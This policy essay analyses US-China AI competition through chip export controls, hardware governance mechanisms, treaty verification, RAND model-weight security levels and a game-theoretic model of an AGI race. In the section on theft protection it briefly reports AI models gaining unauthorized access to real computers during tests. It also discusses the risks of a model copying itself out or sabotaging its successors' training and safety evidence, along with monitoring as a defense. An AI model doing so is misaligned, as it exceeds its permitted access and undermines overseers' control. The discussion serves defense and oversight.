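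In that second commentary, from the spring of 2025, Heim changed the measure of success to total compute. He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year but told policymakers not to panic, because the United States had far more compute overall. He compared chips to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make an excellent product, but it cannot make many products, try out new ones or supply the world. He also compared AI systems to virtual employees, so the country with more chips would have more of them working in drug discovery, logistics and AI research.

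Heim wrote in the commentary that the United States had roughly ten times China's compute. The accompanying chart shows the United States with 77% of the total and China with 12%, a ratio of about 6.4, but his argument holds with either figure.

### The gap at the end of 2026

More recent estimates fall on both sides of Heim's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%. That count excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an article for the research organization Forethought, put the American advantage at nine to one. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), put it at seven to one.

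| Estimate | What it covers | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim, spring 2025 | Total compute capacity | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Ownership at the end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 13 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where compute has ended up since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | AI compute | Not given | Not given | 9 |
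| Wang, November 2026 | Compute capacity | Not given | Not given | 7 |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in what they count, such as whether they include smuggled compute. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled compute would make up about a third of China's total, so leaving it out changes the ratio a great deal. Still, no estimate puts the American advantage below six to one.

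The gap between models is much smaller. Wang thinks American laboratories lead by six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026) also gives nine months as the upper end in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put China's shortfall on benchmarks at a record low of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. Heim was therefore wrong to forecast that China would draw level in 2025, but right that the gap between models could narrow while the gap in compute stayed wide.

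This supports Heim's argument but also complicates the case for chip controls. If seven times the compute gives a lead of well under a year, compute cannot be the only factor. Developers can also improve a model through distillation, which means training it on the answers of a stronger one. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, although Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts also see other explanations for the companies' progress. Chip controls do little to stop distillation because it requires access to a model's answers, not to the hardware that produced them.

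Heim would answer that the advantage shows up in how much AI is used. Some evidence supports this. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. RAND researchers (2026) found that American language models still dominated worldwide, even though Chinese ones cost between a sixth and a quarter as much. But they attributed this to an early start and better models, which suggests that much of the American lead came from the quality gap Heim told officials not to fixate on.

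### Chinese chips

Another objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry, leaving the United States with neither the sales nor the influence. Beijing does want domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand, Tom's Hardware reports, and the market researcher TrendForce expected them to take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

Chinese chipmakers can replace Nvidia in Chinese data centers more easily than they can match its total output. Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because each Huawei chip is much weaker, Huawei's total output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached a similar figure using different production assumptions.

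SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, was more optimistic about Chinese production. It calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of dies a year if they used all their advanced capacity for Huawei's chips. The two views can be reconciled because a die is useless for most AI work without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Epoch AI found that memory was the constraint on Huawei's output in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, and even a large increase in smuggled memory would not make it competitive.

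The objection is right about China's aims but overstates how quickly China can achieve them, at least for this decade. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory matter more here than controls on finished chips, because a ban on finished chips alone would shift customers to Huawei.

The cost of export controls in lost American sales also depends on whether demand for chips exceeds supply. In 2026 chip factories could not keep up with demand, according to a May report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). While that lasts, Nvidia can sell the chips it cannot sell to China elsewhere. If demand fell, the same controls would cost the company much more.

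In the RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) call for a "recalibration of export controls" and more support for American open models because they worry about Chinese influence in countries that adopt Chinese technology. They share Heim's aim of American leadership but disagree about how to achieve it.

### Controls inside the chip

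A ban treats every buyer in a country alike, whether the buyer designs missiles or reads medical scans. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that can report, limit or verify how a chip is used, might allow finer distinctions. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), examined how such features could make it safe to exempt some chips from the export rules. Matheny had suggested a similar exception for harmless uses.

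Kulp and colleagues discussed two mechanisms. The first, offline licensing, lets a chip work only for a limited time or amount of computation before it needs a new license. CNAS (2024) describes a version in which a security module on the chip checks for a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If the regulator learns that a chip has been smuggled, or if the owner refuses an inspection, the regulator withholds the next key, and the chip slows or stops without anyone having to locate it.

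The second mechanism, the "fixed set", would limit large training runs. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. A chip with this feature would communicate at full speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance. A hospital could still run a model on one group, but a developer who bought a thousand groups could not easily join them into one supercomputer.

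Location checks would address smuggling more directly. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, and using several servers can narrow down the area. The check can show that a chip is still near Singapore, but a slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays can slow a reply as much as distance can.

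O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, were interested in safety as well as smuggling. They considered chips that could provide trustworthy reports about how much compute a training run had used and how its developer had arranged the cluster. A regulator could ask for such reports from a laboratory in California as readily as from one in Shenzhen. (Kulp was a fellow at RAND at the time, and the paper includes a note that the views are not RAND's.)

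Apple already uses similar features to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check chips in its data centers, as CNAS (2024) noted. But a government with physical possession of a chip can use laboratories that few iPhone owners have to open it, probe its circuits and try to extract the key. One success might unlock many chips if they share a design flaw. Kulp and colleagues devoted much of their paper to these attacks and possible protections against them. The mechanisms also do nothing about the millions of chips already sold without them, or about chips that Huawei makes.

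### Using chips to verify a treaty

The same tools could let rival countries check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp, Heim and colleagues argue that even enemies might agree to limits if they feared that AI would spread weapons of mass destruction or escape human control, but that neither would accept limits without a way to check that the other was complying. An agreement might, for example, require developers to test powerful models for their ability to help make such weapons before releasing them widely.

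Verification requires inspectors to confirm that a country has accurately described the computing it declares and has no large undeclared computing elsewhere. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller users would not be monitored. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, any one of which could in principle catch a violation.

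| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and a supplier that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing, while trusted chips rerun part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted clusters |
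| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each country's agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The layers that depend on people could start soon because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress. They also warn that monitoring could expose trade secrets or concentrate power, particularly if the device that checks a chip can also switch it off, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Even if verification worked perfectly, a rule might not be worth verifying, since a limit on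 computing operations may have little to do with the danger.

Export controls make part of this harder, because a country can more easily account for chips it bought openly than for smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute have been smuggled, enough for more than a hundred clusters of 5,000 chips each. Beijing could declare these chips under a treaty, but Washington would have no reliable sales records to check the declaration against. As China relies more on Huawei, features in American chips can also reveal less about its computing.

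Controls can also use up leverage. While China wants American chips, the United States can offer them in return for inspections. A complete ban leaves nothing further to withhold, and an offer to lift it is worth little once Chinese factories can meet demand. Until then, though, the United States can offer to lift the ban in exchange for concessions. Baker and colleagues suggest that verified limits on how buyers use chips could replace bans on whole countries, achieving the same security aims while American companies earned more. Huawei's memory shortage means such an offer would remain valuable for some years, if American leaders were willing to make it.

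Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a proposal for safety inspections is another way to hold China back. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, said that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* begins its history of the controls with that statement. Supporters of verification can fairly respond that it exists for countries that distrust each other, and Baker and colleagues cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a government still has to believe that it will gain something by accepting inspections.

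### Which concern the chip controls serve

Lin and Heim wrote about countering China's AI ambitions, and Heim's later commentary is about transforming the American economy and leading AI deployment worldwide. Neither mentions engineered pathogens or loss of control, and neither recommendation depends on the risk of catastrophe.

Without competition with China as a motive, the case for chip controls would change considerably. A government concerned only about catastrophe might still want fewer chips in China, because fewer developers near the frontier would mean fewer chances of an accident, but it would worry about another developer in California for the same reason. It would probably want conditions on every large training run, wherever it took place, and would see no point in rules that kept three quarters of a company's chips in friendly countries. Keeping China behind does not make an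 American laboratory test its models more carefully. It may remove one excuse for haste, but the laboratory still has American competitors.

Chip controls may also work for longer against a rival country than against misuse. Competition depends on how far behind the rival is, and a country with a seventh of the compute may stay behind for as long as that ratio holds. Misuse requires only a fixed level of ability, such as competent help with designing a virus, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year. On the trends that Lin and Heim cite, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $25 million in a year and $100,000 in five. A control that made compute ten times as expensive for a would-be attacker would therefore cause a delay of only about 20 months.

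In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) turns this idea into an economic model. Each actor weighs the value of a dangerous capability against the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worthwhile and the government has more of them to watch, until enforcement may cost more than the government can sustain. Export controls raise the cost of getting the capability, which delays its spread but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma recommends using the delay to put safeguards around whatever else an attacker needs to cause harm with AI. For a biological weapon, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help no matter where the AI model came from.

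The remaining argument is that a lead gives the United States room to be cautious. Parrack thinks the American advantage in compute is large enough for the country to slow down with little or no loss of overall speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, agree that slowing down is desirable but ask how it would affect the gap with China. Part of China's ability comes from distillation, smuggled chips and other American sources. They argue that cutting these off would make a slowdown safer, and they focus especially on distillation because it may matter a lot and be comparatively fixable. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds that Washington would need to get Beijing to show matching restraint.

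In all three, chip controls could reduce catastrophic risk because American developers would use their lead over China to slow down. Heim's commentaries instead recommend using the lead to deploy AI more widely. The same export rule could support either approach, but only slowing down would allow more time to test models.

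## Protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

Chip controls raise the cost of training a powerful model, but a rival who steals a finished one avoids that cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who stole such a model could run it for about half a cent per 750 words, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. China or a criminal group could gain a leading model this way.

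Matheny asked Congress in 2023 for security requirements in federal contracts, and the Biden administration later required licenses to export unpublished weights. But export licensing does not prevent theft, and Matheny did not describe in his short statements what good security would involve.

### The 2024 study

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Six were national security officials, six came from the information security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four more had previously worked at such companies. These 18, more than half of the total, knew which security measures were practical, but some also had a stake in which measures count as reasonable. Lahav, a co-author, has a different interest because he is chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company.

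The report's acknowledgments include Paul Christiano, known for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director. Its advisers therefore covered both AI safety and national security, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

The researchers also searched academic papers, government documents, company security reports and news coverage for real attacks. They listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an intruder to get closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that it had worked, if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The vectors fall into nine categories, which are malicious code, stolen credentials, flaws in access controls, ways around those controls, weaknesses specific to AI, interception and other access to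 networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and planted employees.

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Encryption helps little if an employee with access takes a bribe or someone has left a less protected copy on another machine.

Experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for amateurs, professional hackers and crime syndicates but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

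These ratings are informed judgments, and they are least certain for the most capable attackers. The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do but disagreed about states. Published cases cannot resolve that disagreement, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. Readers cannot check this claim, but if it is right, a study of known attacks would underestimate the danger.

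### The five security levels

Each security level describes a system that can probably withstand one class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which include the rough size of each attacker's operation.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
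| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state support |

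SL3 is meant to stop insiders, who may have little money or skill but already have access. To reach this level, a company keeps the weights in a few closely managed systems and lets staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. It also runs a program to detect insider threats, hires an elite outside team to attack its defenses, and builds two independent layers of security in case one fails.

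At SL4, a company replaces ordinary software with hardware at critical points. For example, it isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. If the weights take up one terabyte and the only outgoing connection carries one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team time to notice. Some experts thought such limits incredibly useful, while others said they would be ineffective and would interfere with legitimate work. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of security and the vetting of investors.

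Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which a processor protects data from the rest of the machine even while working on it. Experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Nevo and colleagues therefore asked for it only "when available".

Nevo and colleagues wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. A company would have to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies used to serve customers, and supervise everyone who had access. It would also need eight independent layers of security, and would have to make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source.

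The experts' views on the top two levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Because they disagreed so widely, the measures listed for SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most against China, are best read as proposals. Nevo and colleagues also left open how much security any particular model needs.

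### What the leading laboratories say in 2026

No leading laboratory appears to have publicly claimed to meet any of RAND's security levels. Google and Anthropic instead use the levels in recommendations for the whole industry.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its security recommendations on a model's abilities. For a model that could seriously help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. Google adopted the goals of RAND's levels but not their lists of measures. It may accept less security if other companies don't protect similar models any better, or if it decides that the benefits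 of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve protections under its own ASL-3 standard. It mentions SL4 only in its advice to the industry, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons or automate the work of top research teams.

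Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some commitments, including one to a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind and be less able to make AI safe. When it announced the change in February 2026, Anthropic also cited the finding by Nevo and colleagues that SL5 was not possible as a reason for weakening its commitments.

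Anthropic reported in an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built prototype environments with extreme security to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It hopes to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. But it thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends SL4 for systems with roughly that ability, which could arrive before the security improvements are finished.

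Outside estimates put the industry at or below SL3. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) rates security at frontier companies as roughly SL3, with a few measures at Anthropic closer to SL4. In *Security*, an undated talk for the research organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. Neither estimate is based on an inspection. If they are about right, the laboratories can keep out most criminals but not a determined state.

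Even when a model's weights are well protected, people can gain unauthorized access to the model in other ways. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day of its limited release. Unauthorized use of a model is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can still cut off the user.

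### Why either concern justifies protecting weights

Either catastrophic risk or competition with China would be reason enough to protect model weights, which is less clearly true of chip controls. A government worried only about catastrophe would still want to keep a model that could help design a pathogen away from people who would strip out its safeguards, and one worried only about competition would still not want China to get for free what an American company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Nevo and colleagues give both commercial and national security reasons for protecting weights, and their case does not depend on the United States staying ahead.

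The two concerns can still require different levels of protection. Google recommends only Level 2+ for a model that could help with biological weapons, partly because the people it would help most are unlikely to be skilled at stealing models. A state that can defeat SL3 probably has its own weapons scientists. Someone worried mainly about amateurs making biological weapons might therefore accept protection near SL3, while someone worried about China's intelligence agencies would want SL4 or SL5.

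That reasoning assumes that a state would keep a stolen model to itself. It might leak the model, sell it, or run it with weaker controls than the developer used. The assumption matters most for a model that can do AI research, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build something much more dangerous. Google warns that this could be catastrophic and recommends SL4, even though it would hinder innovation. For the most powerful models, then, both concerns justify a high level of security.

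Concern about catastrophic risk and concern about competition would again lead to different security policies if China accepted credible safety rules. Anthropic recommends security against the strongest likely attackers who are not bound by such rules, and says that parties that are bound by them need not treat each other as threats to their weights. A government concerned only with competition would not relax its security even then, because a careful Chinese laboratory would still be a competitor.

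### Why know-how is harder to contain

Thieves can also steal the knowledge of how to build models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the 2024 framework to "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include ways to train a model, improve it after its main training, and run it efficiently.

The researchers held a workshop with ten experts in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten more experts contributed separately. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defenses would help. They answered yes or no to each question, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point score. The researchers then compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the defenses to find levels that were too weak or too strict. The method gives a useful ranking but little information about how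 likely any attack is.

They identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six were new, including drawing secrets out of someone in conversation and the risk from former employees. They also defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. A company has to secure its weights to an appropriate level before adding the insight security measures.

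| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important devices and private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff, and protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorized staff, and a ban on personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, strict rules on foreign travel, and review of what employees publish |
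| ISL5 | No one working in more than one top compartment, no remote work, and living quarters on site |

Model weights are a very large file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. But know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and staff need it to do their jobs. A valuable idea may be short enough to give away in a phone call, as workshop participants said of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Limits on the flow of data would not stop such a leak. Experts rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because those attacks depend on the victim's carelessness.

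The experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth their cost. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a company should protect.

Competition with China matters more to the case for protecting research secrets than to the case for protecting model weights. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, which China has and most terrorist groups lack. A better method would also let Chinese companies do more with the chips they have, partly offsetting export controls. The main exceptions are cheap techniques for improving a finished model, since a small group could apply them to a model whose weights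 are already public. Someone concerned only about misuse would probably protect those techniques and worry much less about the rest.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The two concerns conflict when the stolen know-how makes AI safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. They point out that an adversary who had stolen the method before publication could have greatly improved both the usefulness of its models and their "alignment", meaning how well they follow people's intentions. The theft would have been a serious competitive loss, but partly good news for someone worried about Chinese models escaping control.

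Protecting weights interferes less with outside scrutiny than protecting research secrets does, because an evaluator can question a model through a restricted interface without being able to copy it. But to judge whether a company has the model under control, the evaluator may also need to know how the company trained it, where it runs and how staff monitor it. A company at ISL4 would keep much of that information in separate compartments.

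Outside review can find problems that readers would miss if they saw only a company's conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on was weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

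Anthropic removes some details from its public security plans, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers. The second reason is sound, since a full list of defenses would reveal their weak points. But the secrecy also prevents the public from checking how secure the company is. Members of Congress have had trouble getting answers too. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully explained which models and time period its review covered, or whether anyone had warned it beforehand.

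One compromise is to embed independent evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic has committed to doing this, giving them deeper access than outsiders usually get, and plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support it. Evaluators could go through the same background checks as staff, though an inspector sent by China under a treaty would be unlikely to pass them.

### What theft protection leaves undone

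Nevo and colleagues note that securing copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. They don't study the decision to publish, but they say it should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. Competition with China can be a reason to publish, which is why Daniels and Dohmen want more support for American open models in countries that might otherwise adopt Chinese ones. Concern about misuse is a reason to withhold any model that could help someone make a weapon.

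Security at American AI companies also has no effect on what Chinese companies publish. DeepSeek releases its weights, and by most estimates Chinese models trail American ones by less than a year. If a Chinese company published a model with a dangerous ability, protecting the American model that had it first would have delayed misuse by only months.

The argument that the United States should stay ahead so that it can be careful depends on preventing theft. A country cannot use its lead to test its models if a rival can erase that lead by copying them. But the security levels do not require companies to use a secure lead for testing.

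Competition can also weaken security. SL4 makes work slower and less convenient, so a company that adopts it alone may lose ground to others. This gives companies a reason to delay SL4 even if they fear China enough to want it. A common legal requirement would reduce the incentive to delay by imposing similar burdens on every American developer.

Finally, a company that prevents all theft of its weights can still fail to control its own model. The two problems overlap a little. Google points out that security against theft also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company, but adds that RAND's framework was not specifically designed for such risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models, none of them stolen, gained unauthorized access to real computers because of a mistake in the setup of a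 test.

Anthropic also considers that a model working inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. The model could do this without its weights leaving the company. Anthropic's proposed defenses include reviewing the code that models write, monitoring what they do, and gathering evidence on whether they tend to deceive their users.

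## RAND's mathematical models of a race to AGI

Chip controls and protection against theft both make it harder for a second country to catch up, which makes first place more valuable. Whether a government then hurries or holds back depends largely on what it expects its rival to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised its most famous example at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it the prisoner's dilemma. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if both betray than if both stay silent. Abraham and colleagues ask when a race to AGI has the same structure.

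### Two countries and one choice

In the model, two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added catastrophic risk.

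A country's expected payoff is the average of A and B, weighted by its chances of coming first and second, minus c if anyone has accelerated.

| This country's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Subtracting the top row from the bottom row gives the gain from accelerating:

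against a cautious rival: (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

against an accelerating rival: (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The value of a head start is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much better first place is than second. The loss c drops out of the second line because a country whose rival accelerates incurs c whatever it does.

If the head start is worth more than c, each country does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the head start is worth less than c, each country does better by matching its rival, and the game is a coordination game of a kind that some writers on AI call a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

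Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate these values. A head start is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the payoffs to one country are as follows.

| What happens | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| This country is cautious and the rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

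When c is 10, a country gets a higher payoff by accelerating whatever its rival does: 66 instead of 60 if the rival is cautious, and 50 instead of 34 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 if they had been cautious. When c is 25, accelerating against a cautious rival lowers a country's payoff from 60 to 51, so neither has a reason to move first. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, because it then gets 35 instead of 19.

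The race creates no benefit in either case. A country that accelerates alone gains 16 at its rival's expense, and both lose c. This follows from assuming that AGI is certain to arrive and that nobody benefits from its arriving sooner. Someone who expects AGI to cure diseases would reject the second assumption and might accept some risk to get it sooner.

### How each framing moves the inequality

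The competition framing emphasizes what a country gains by being first, which increases A − B, while the catastrophic-risk framing emphasizes c. These terms are on opposite sides of the same inequality, so an official who makes both arguments to the same audience may undo the effect of one with the other. Suppose both governments put c at 25 and the game is one of coordination. If new talk of wonder weapons then convinces them that first place is worth 170 instead of 100, the value of a head start rises to 0.2 × 150 = 30, which exceeds c, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

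However, emphasizing catastrophe is not enough to end the race. In this model, mutual acceleration is a Nash equilibrium no matter how large c is, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. A greater fear of catastrophe makes mutual caution a second equilibrium, but the countries still have to reach it.

The payoffs also determine how much trust that would take, although Abraham and colleagues do not calculate it. If a country thinks its rival will be cautious with probability q, its own caution avoids an expected loss of q × c but gives up a head start worth 16. Caution is the better choice only if q is greater than 16/c. The country must therefore be more than 64% confident that its rival will be cautious when c is 25, and more than 16% confident when c is 100.

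Both countries in the model also hold the same beliefs, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If Washington puts c at 25 but Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does, and Washington, expecting this, will accelerate too. In this case, convincing only Americans that AGI is dangerous would not change the outcome.

A less obvious approach is to make second place better. If the winner credibly promised to share enough of the benefits to raise B from 20 to 60, a head start would be worth only 0.2 × 40 = 8, and mutual caution would be stable even with c at 10. Theft could have the same effect, because a loser who can copy the winner's AI model has not lost much. Either concern would justify protecting model weights on other grounds, but in this mathematical model, protecting them makes first place more valuable and a race more tempting. The weights still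 need guarding because criminals could take them too, but this effect suggests combining better security with some agreement about sharing the benefits.

The paper's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but the algebra fits a coordination game equally well. Abraham and colleagues write that incentives will keep favoring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. The model supports this if the head start is currently worth more than c, or if the countries don't trust each other. The United States and China seem to distrust each other, but nobody has measured the numbers needed to tell whether the head start is worth more than c.

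### As AGI gets closer

Countries can change their pace as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. In each round, with probability p, AGI does not arrive, both countries collect an interim return from the AI they have built so far, and play continues. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs already described, and the game ends.

In the simpler version, each country picks one pace and keeps to it until the end. Mutual caution is then stable if

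((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here C is the interim return to each country in a round when both are cautious, and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. The second bracketed expression is the gain from accelerating against a cautious rival, which is 16 − 10 = 6 in the first example. The right-hand side is the amount by which the interim return from caution exceeds that from acceleration.

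The fraction (1 − p)/p makes the date of AGI matter because its inverse, p/(1 − p), is the average number of rounds in which countries collect interim returns before AGI arrives. If p is 0.9, they can expect nine such rounds. Because the gain of 6 comes only once, the interim return from caution has to be just 6/9, or about 0.67, higher per round. If p is 0.5, they can expect only one round, and the return from caution has to be 6 higher. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant can therefore collapse as AGI approaches, even if neither country becomes more hostile.

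In a dilemma, the condition also requires C to be greater than F, which means careful development would have to pay better than haste even before AGI exists. That could happen if customers avoid unreliable products, as Matheny told the House Science Committee in 2023. But a faster developer usually has something to sell sooner, so one cannot count on careful development paying better.

The effect of time reverses if c is greater than the value of a head start. When c is 25, accelerating against a cautious rival brings a loss of 9. Caution is then stable at p = 0.9 if acceleration yields less than 1 extra per round, and at p = 0.5 if it yields less than 9 extra. With a lower p, AGI is expected sooner, so the catastrophe matters more and the interim profits matter less. A higher p makes cooperation easier to sustain only in the dilemma, though Abraham and colleagues make the claim without that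 qualification.

In a second version, countries can react to what their rival has done. Under a strategy known as the grim trigger, both stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If the interim returns are the same at either pace, the condition for stable caution reduces to

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country that breaks the agreement benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the rival reacts, which has probability 1 − p. But it also starts a race that will reduce its payoff by c. If c is 10 and the head start is worth 16, both countries stay cautious as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5%. The threat of retaliation can therefore sustain cooperation even when the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once.

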